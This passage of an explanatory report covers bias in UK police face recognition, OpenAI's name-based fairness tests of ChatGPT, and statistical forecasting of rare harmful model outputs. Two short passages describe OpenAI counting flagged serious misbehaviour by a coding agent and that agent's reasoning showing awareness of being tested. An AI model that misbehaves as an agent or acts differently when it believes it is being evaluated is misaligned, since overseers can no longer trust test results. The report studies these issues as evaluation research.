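These estimates may not carry over to the real database, which is about 100 times larger than the test database and isn't balanced by group. If its photographs follow the arrest figures, it has over 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test database (about 13 million), but only about six times as many of Black women. White men's false-positive rate could therefore rise much more than Black women's, which would narrow the ratio. Real photographs are also often worse than the volunteers', and the laboratory notes that poorer images may need a different threshold.

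### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias from the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

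Whether this was reasonable depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the published figures don't show. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 reduced correct matches by only about two percentage points and removed nearly all the false matches. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the lost leads were false. But the right person may score low in blurred security-camera images, so the police may have lost many correct matches.

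The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office's summary says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person, if present, in more than 99% of searches. The laboratory measured this rate as 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting was probably 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of the searches for Black women in the test gave a false positive. The summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

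Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

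The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in operation in early 2026. That offers limited assurance, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant difference in false positives for the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. A better algorithm may correctly identify more people at a strict threshold, but the benefit depends on police using that threshold.

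### What human review catches

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting. Supporters can also point to successes, such as the man in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* who admitted burgling 79 properties after police identified him through a retrospective search.

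Reviewers seem to reject most of the possible matches they see. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that only about 2% of 4,006 searches in 2023–24 gave a positive match. Across the UK, 56% of searches returned a possible match before the threshold rose in 2024, though the two figures are only roughly comparable.

This doesn't show how often reviewers accept a wrong face, and the laboratory left human review out of its test. Review could also leave the disparity intact. If reviewers caught 99% of false matches in every group, all the rates would fall by a factor of 100, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

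According to police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", as DIGIT reported.

Inspections in 2026 found that the safeguards didn't always work. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that five police forces audited by the data regulator complied with the rules less well for retrospective searches than for live face recognition. According to CaraComp, the police inspectorate found in November that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag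 people from ethnic minorities.

CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the brief change in 2024. Police were probably not using anything like the stricter threshold, unless the two figures count matches differently. The inspectors also found that forces did not always record their use of the technology, which makes it hard to trace people police wrongly suspected.

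On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says it will create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

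## ChatGPT and users' names: rare differences at very large scale

British police run hundreds of thousands of face searches a year, but people send language models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At that scale, a disparity in one reply out of a thousand affects many people, but a test of a few hundred prompt pairs will probably miss it. OpenAI found that changing the user's name leads to harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's replies at about this rate.

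### How OpenAI compared replies across names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In a study published in 2024 and revised in 2025, OpenAI tested whether the name changes the reply to an otherwise identical request. The study examines what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, which is fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most audits in earlier sections concern people being assessed by someone else, such as job applicants or patients.

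OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, describes tests of six language models on 66 tasks in nine domains, covering two genders and four races and ethnicities. The researchers generated replies to the same request for users with different names. They then used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the difference between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". The model interpreted this as early childhood education when the user had a woman's name and as electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

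OpenAI was able to study a large number of private chats because it used a model as the rater. Software first removed personal information, and the model's ratings were combined into totals. To check the ratings, OpenAI asked crowd workers to judge examples from two public collections of conversations. The model's ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on some kinds of racial stereotype, so the results for race are less certain.

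The rater found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, but the rate reached about 1% in some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, had the highest rates. Open-ended tasks with long replies, such as writing a story, produced more stereotypes than other tasks.

These rates cover only part of what could go wrong. OpenAI notes that not every user tells ChatGPT their name, and that other information about a user probably affects replies too. The study also focused on English text conversations and common American names.

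### The name test on newer models

OpenAI was still using a version of this test in mid-2026. The system card (a report on safety tests) for its GPT-5.6 models describes conversations in which the user gives a name typical of men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The rater is still GPT-4o. OpenAI shows the scores in a chart but doesn't discuss them in the text.

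The test now uses more than 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini often gave biased replies to them. OpenAI describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary use, and it divides the result by ten and publishes that figure as its estimate of the expected bias.

Difficult prompts make rare failures easier to find, but dividing by ten is only right if the same prompts are difficult for the new model. GPT-5.6's worst failures may be on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well, and this test would miss them. Regression to the mean could also make newer models look better than they are, since some of the 600 prompts probably looked bad for GPT-4o mini partly by chance.

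GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its safety tests. They use difficult conversations, so their error rates do not represent average use. These rates are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how many people will receive a bad reply.

### How many cases a low rate produces

If an event happens in a fraction r of uses, n uses will produce rn cases on average. The chance that it never appears in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to four rates.

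| True rate | Expected cases in a million uses | Chance that 400 tests find none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1.8% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 67% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 96% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.96% | about 3 million |

A test of 400 pairs, the number in Veldanda's audit, would miss a one-in-1,000 event two times out of three. If the test finds no cases, a rate of up to about 0.75% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level, because (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05 when r is about 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs tested gives approximately the same limit. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 7,500 cases.

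The same arithmetic applies to much larger tests. OpenAI reran 50,319 of its employees' tasks to estimate how often GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, would misbehave as a coding agent. It reports 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, 36% fewer than the previous model's 66. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to 57%. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, but that is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.006%, or 60 cases per million tasks.

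The number of people affected depends on how often ChatGPT's replies draw on a user's name. Suppose the chatbot gives a billion replies a day and one in ten uses a stored name. If 0.1% of those that use a name were stereotyped, that would be 100,000 replies a day. Few recipients would know, because nobody sees the reply that a user with another name would have got.

An average rate of 0.1% could also come from a rate of 10% on one request in a hundred and zero on the rest, a pattern that a small test would probably miss. If an auditor spread 400 pairs evenly over 66 tasks, each task would get about six. For a task with a rate of 1%, six pairs would include no cases about 94% of the time.

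### Forecasting the worst query

Testing millions of prompts is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict rare outputs from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has a probability p of producing the unwanted output. A query with p = 0.01 will usually look safe in a single test, but it is 10,000 times as likely to produce that output as one with p = 0.000001. Measuring p therefore provides information even when the test produces no failures.

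The method first converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is the tail of an exponential distribution. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives three possible shapes for the tail of a broad class of distributions. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel type.

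Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that a share 1/n of queries should exceed, and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The published formula for ψ(n) has a minus sign before b, but the plus sign is what follows from the straight line.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of a harmful reply above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives 2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000. The same step gives forecasts of 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000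 queries could therefore produce only harmless replies and still lead to a forecast that the worst query in a million will fail about one time in fifteen.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies.

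Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The Gumbel method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

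The forecast errors appear to be right-skewed. Their average size was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% were smaller than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Nearly all of these errors concern very small probabilities, since the average error in p itself was always below 0.02. But the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand matters a great deal for a service that handles billions of queries.

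The worst query is also not the only source of risk. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the unwanted output, if each runs once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of failure, no single query stands out, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

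Jones and colleagues' experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, a thousand times beyond that range. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but they acknowledge that a forecast based on ten points depends on which queries happen to be in the test. The forecast also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which may stop being true if people find a new use for the chatbot or an attacker adapts to the model.

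### A query's probability depends on its wording

Angell and colleagues focus on measuring p for each query. They had five small models generate 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and another model rated the replies. When only its most likely reply was counted, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 replies to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a small test can have different tails.

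Generating 10,000 replies per query is slow. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply to correct for the change. If a particular harmful reply is 100 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one hundredth of a case. On their benchmarks, this method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many replies as ordinary sampling to match the estimates from 10,000 replies.

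They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. The rewording most likely to get a harmful answer asked much the same thing, but the probability was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

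That example is extreme because it compares the original with the worst of 25 versions. But when the researchers sampled replies directly from the unaltered models for the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner. A model's response to a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to the many ways people ask the same question.

A set of wordings is more useful. Let F(t) be the share of test queries whose probability of a harmful reply is t or less. If new queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

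1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

This test was fairly easy because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both. The result shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence about new subjects. If no test query exceeds t, the formula used with the raw test data gives a chance of zero, so forecasting beyond the worst test query still requires an assumption about the tail.

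### What a forecast of group disparities would need

Neither forecasting study compared groups. Applying their methods to names would first require defining the event to forecast. Instructions for making a poison are harmful whoever asks for them, so a rater can judge one reply at a time. In the ECE example, neither reply is harmful alone, and a rater can see the stereotype only by comparing the two.

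Noise is again a problem when comparing two random replies. If a chatbot took "ECE" to mean early childhood education half the time, whatever the user's name, then in a quarter of pairs only the user with a woman's name would get that reading, which would look like a stereotype. The auditor would have to subtract the pairs in which only the user with a man's name got it, as with the net flips in the triage audit.

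For events that a rater can judge in a single reply, such as an insult, the auditor would estimate the probability for each prompt under each of the two names and take the signed difference. If the probabilities were 0.1% and 0.2%, the difference would be less than two standard errors from zero even with 10,000 replies to each version of the prompt. A test of 1,000 prompts on this scale would take 20 million replies. If the method of Angell and colleagues reduced the number of replies as much here as on their benchmarks, the test would take one or two million, but the method requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor of ChatGPT doesn't have.

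Chance errors are especially damaging to the forecast because it relies on the ten highest values. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of reply 10% of the time to every name, and an auditor collects 100 replies per name for each of 1,000 prompts. The largest measured difference against one group would be about 14 percentage points, all of it from noise. Fitting a line to the top ten differences would produce a forecast for a million prompts based on that noise. The auditor would have to retest those ten prompts, along with matched paraphrases, before fitting the line.

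The auditor should also fit differences that disadvantage women separately from those that disadvantage men. The score ψ is defined only for values between 0 and 1, so it can't take negative differences. Dropping the sign would solve that problem but mix the two directions together. A separate forecast for each direction would show whether one group has the longer tail.

Finally, nobody knows whether the largest differences between groups follow the straight line that Jones and colleagues assume. They found that this assumption often worked for the probability of a dangerous answer, but it may not work for the difference between two probabilities. An auditor could check by forecasting from a small part of the data and comparing the forecast with the rest, as both studies did. The prompts would need to come from real conversations, in the proportions in which people send them, because a forecast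 from OpenAI's 600 difficult prompts would describe a chatbot that receives only difficult prompts.

Realistic prompts may not be enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. When OpenAI reran coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 4.76% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work. The reduction in serious flags was about the same when OpenAI excluded those cases, so test awareness probably didn't cause it.

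### Rating errors add up

When harmful stereotypes are rare, a rater that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose 1,000 out of a million pairs contain a harmful stereotype. A rater that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the flags will be correct, and the measured rate will be 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

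The agreement of more than 90% between GPT-4o and the crowd workers doesn't show how much rating errors affect OpenAI's study. In a representative sample where 0.1% of pairs were harmful, a rater that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. A more useful check would report separately how many harmful pairs the rater missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. The low overall result suggests that false flags were rare, unless the calculation cancelled some of them out. But wrongly flagging even one pair in 2,000 could account for half of a measured rate of 0.1%.

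The problem gets worse when a study counts how many queries ever produce a harmful reply. If a rater wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe queries will have at least one flag after 10,000 replies. Of the five small models, Olmo 3 7B had the fewest harmful replies, and only 17.9% of its requests had a flag after 10,000 replies. If the rater's error rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much above one in 50,000 for this model. It could have been higher for the other models, whose replies were different.

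Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such raters make mistakes. When only a few replies are flagged, people could check them all and remove most of the false flags. Harmful replies that the rater missed are much harder to find because they are scattered among millions of others.

### One shocking reply and many small differences

Forecasts of the worst query are designed for cases where a single failure can cause harm, such as a reply that gives instructions for a weapon. Some name disparities also fit this description, because a single racist reply can hurt the person who receives it. A company would want to know whether to expect such a reply in a million conversations. But one such reply doesn't show that the system generally treats a group worse.

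Other harms come from repetition. If 0.1% of replies are stereotyped, someone who makes 2,000 requests a year can expect two such replies and has an 86% chance of at least one. If the rate is 1% for stories, a teacher who asks for 200 stories a year can also expect two, while a colleague who only asks for help with spreadsheets may get none.

Some patterns are visible only across many replies. OpenAI's study found that stories for users with female names more often had female main characters. Some users might prefer this, and each story could be good on its own, so the researchers also had the rating model look for features that were more common in one group's replies, such as simpler language.

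Such patterns are easier to detect in large samples. Suppose that when two replies differ in complexity, the woman gets the simpler one 53% of the time. In 400 such pairs, the excess over 50% is only 1.2 standard errors, so an auditor would probably dismiss it. In a million pairs, it is 60 standard errors. Women would get the simpler reply in 60,000 more pairs than men, although the worst single pair might look no different from the worst pair in an unbiased system.
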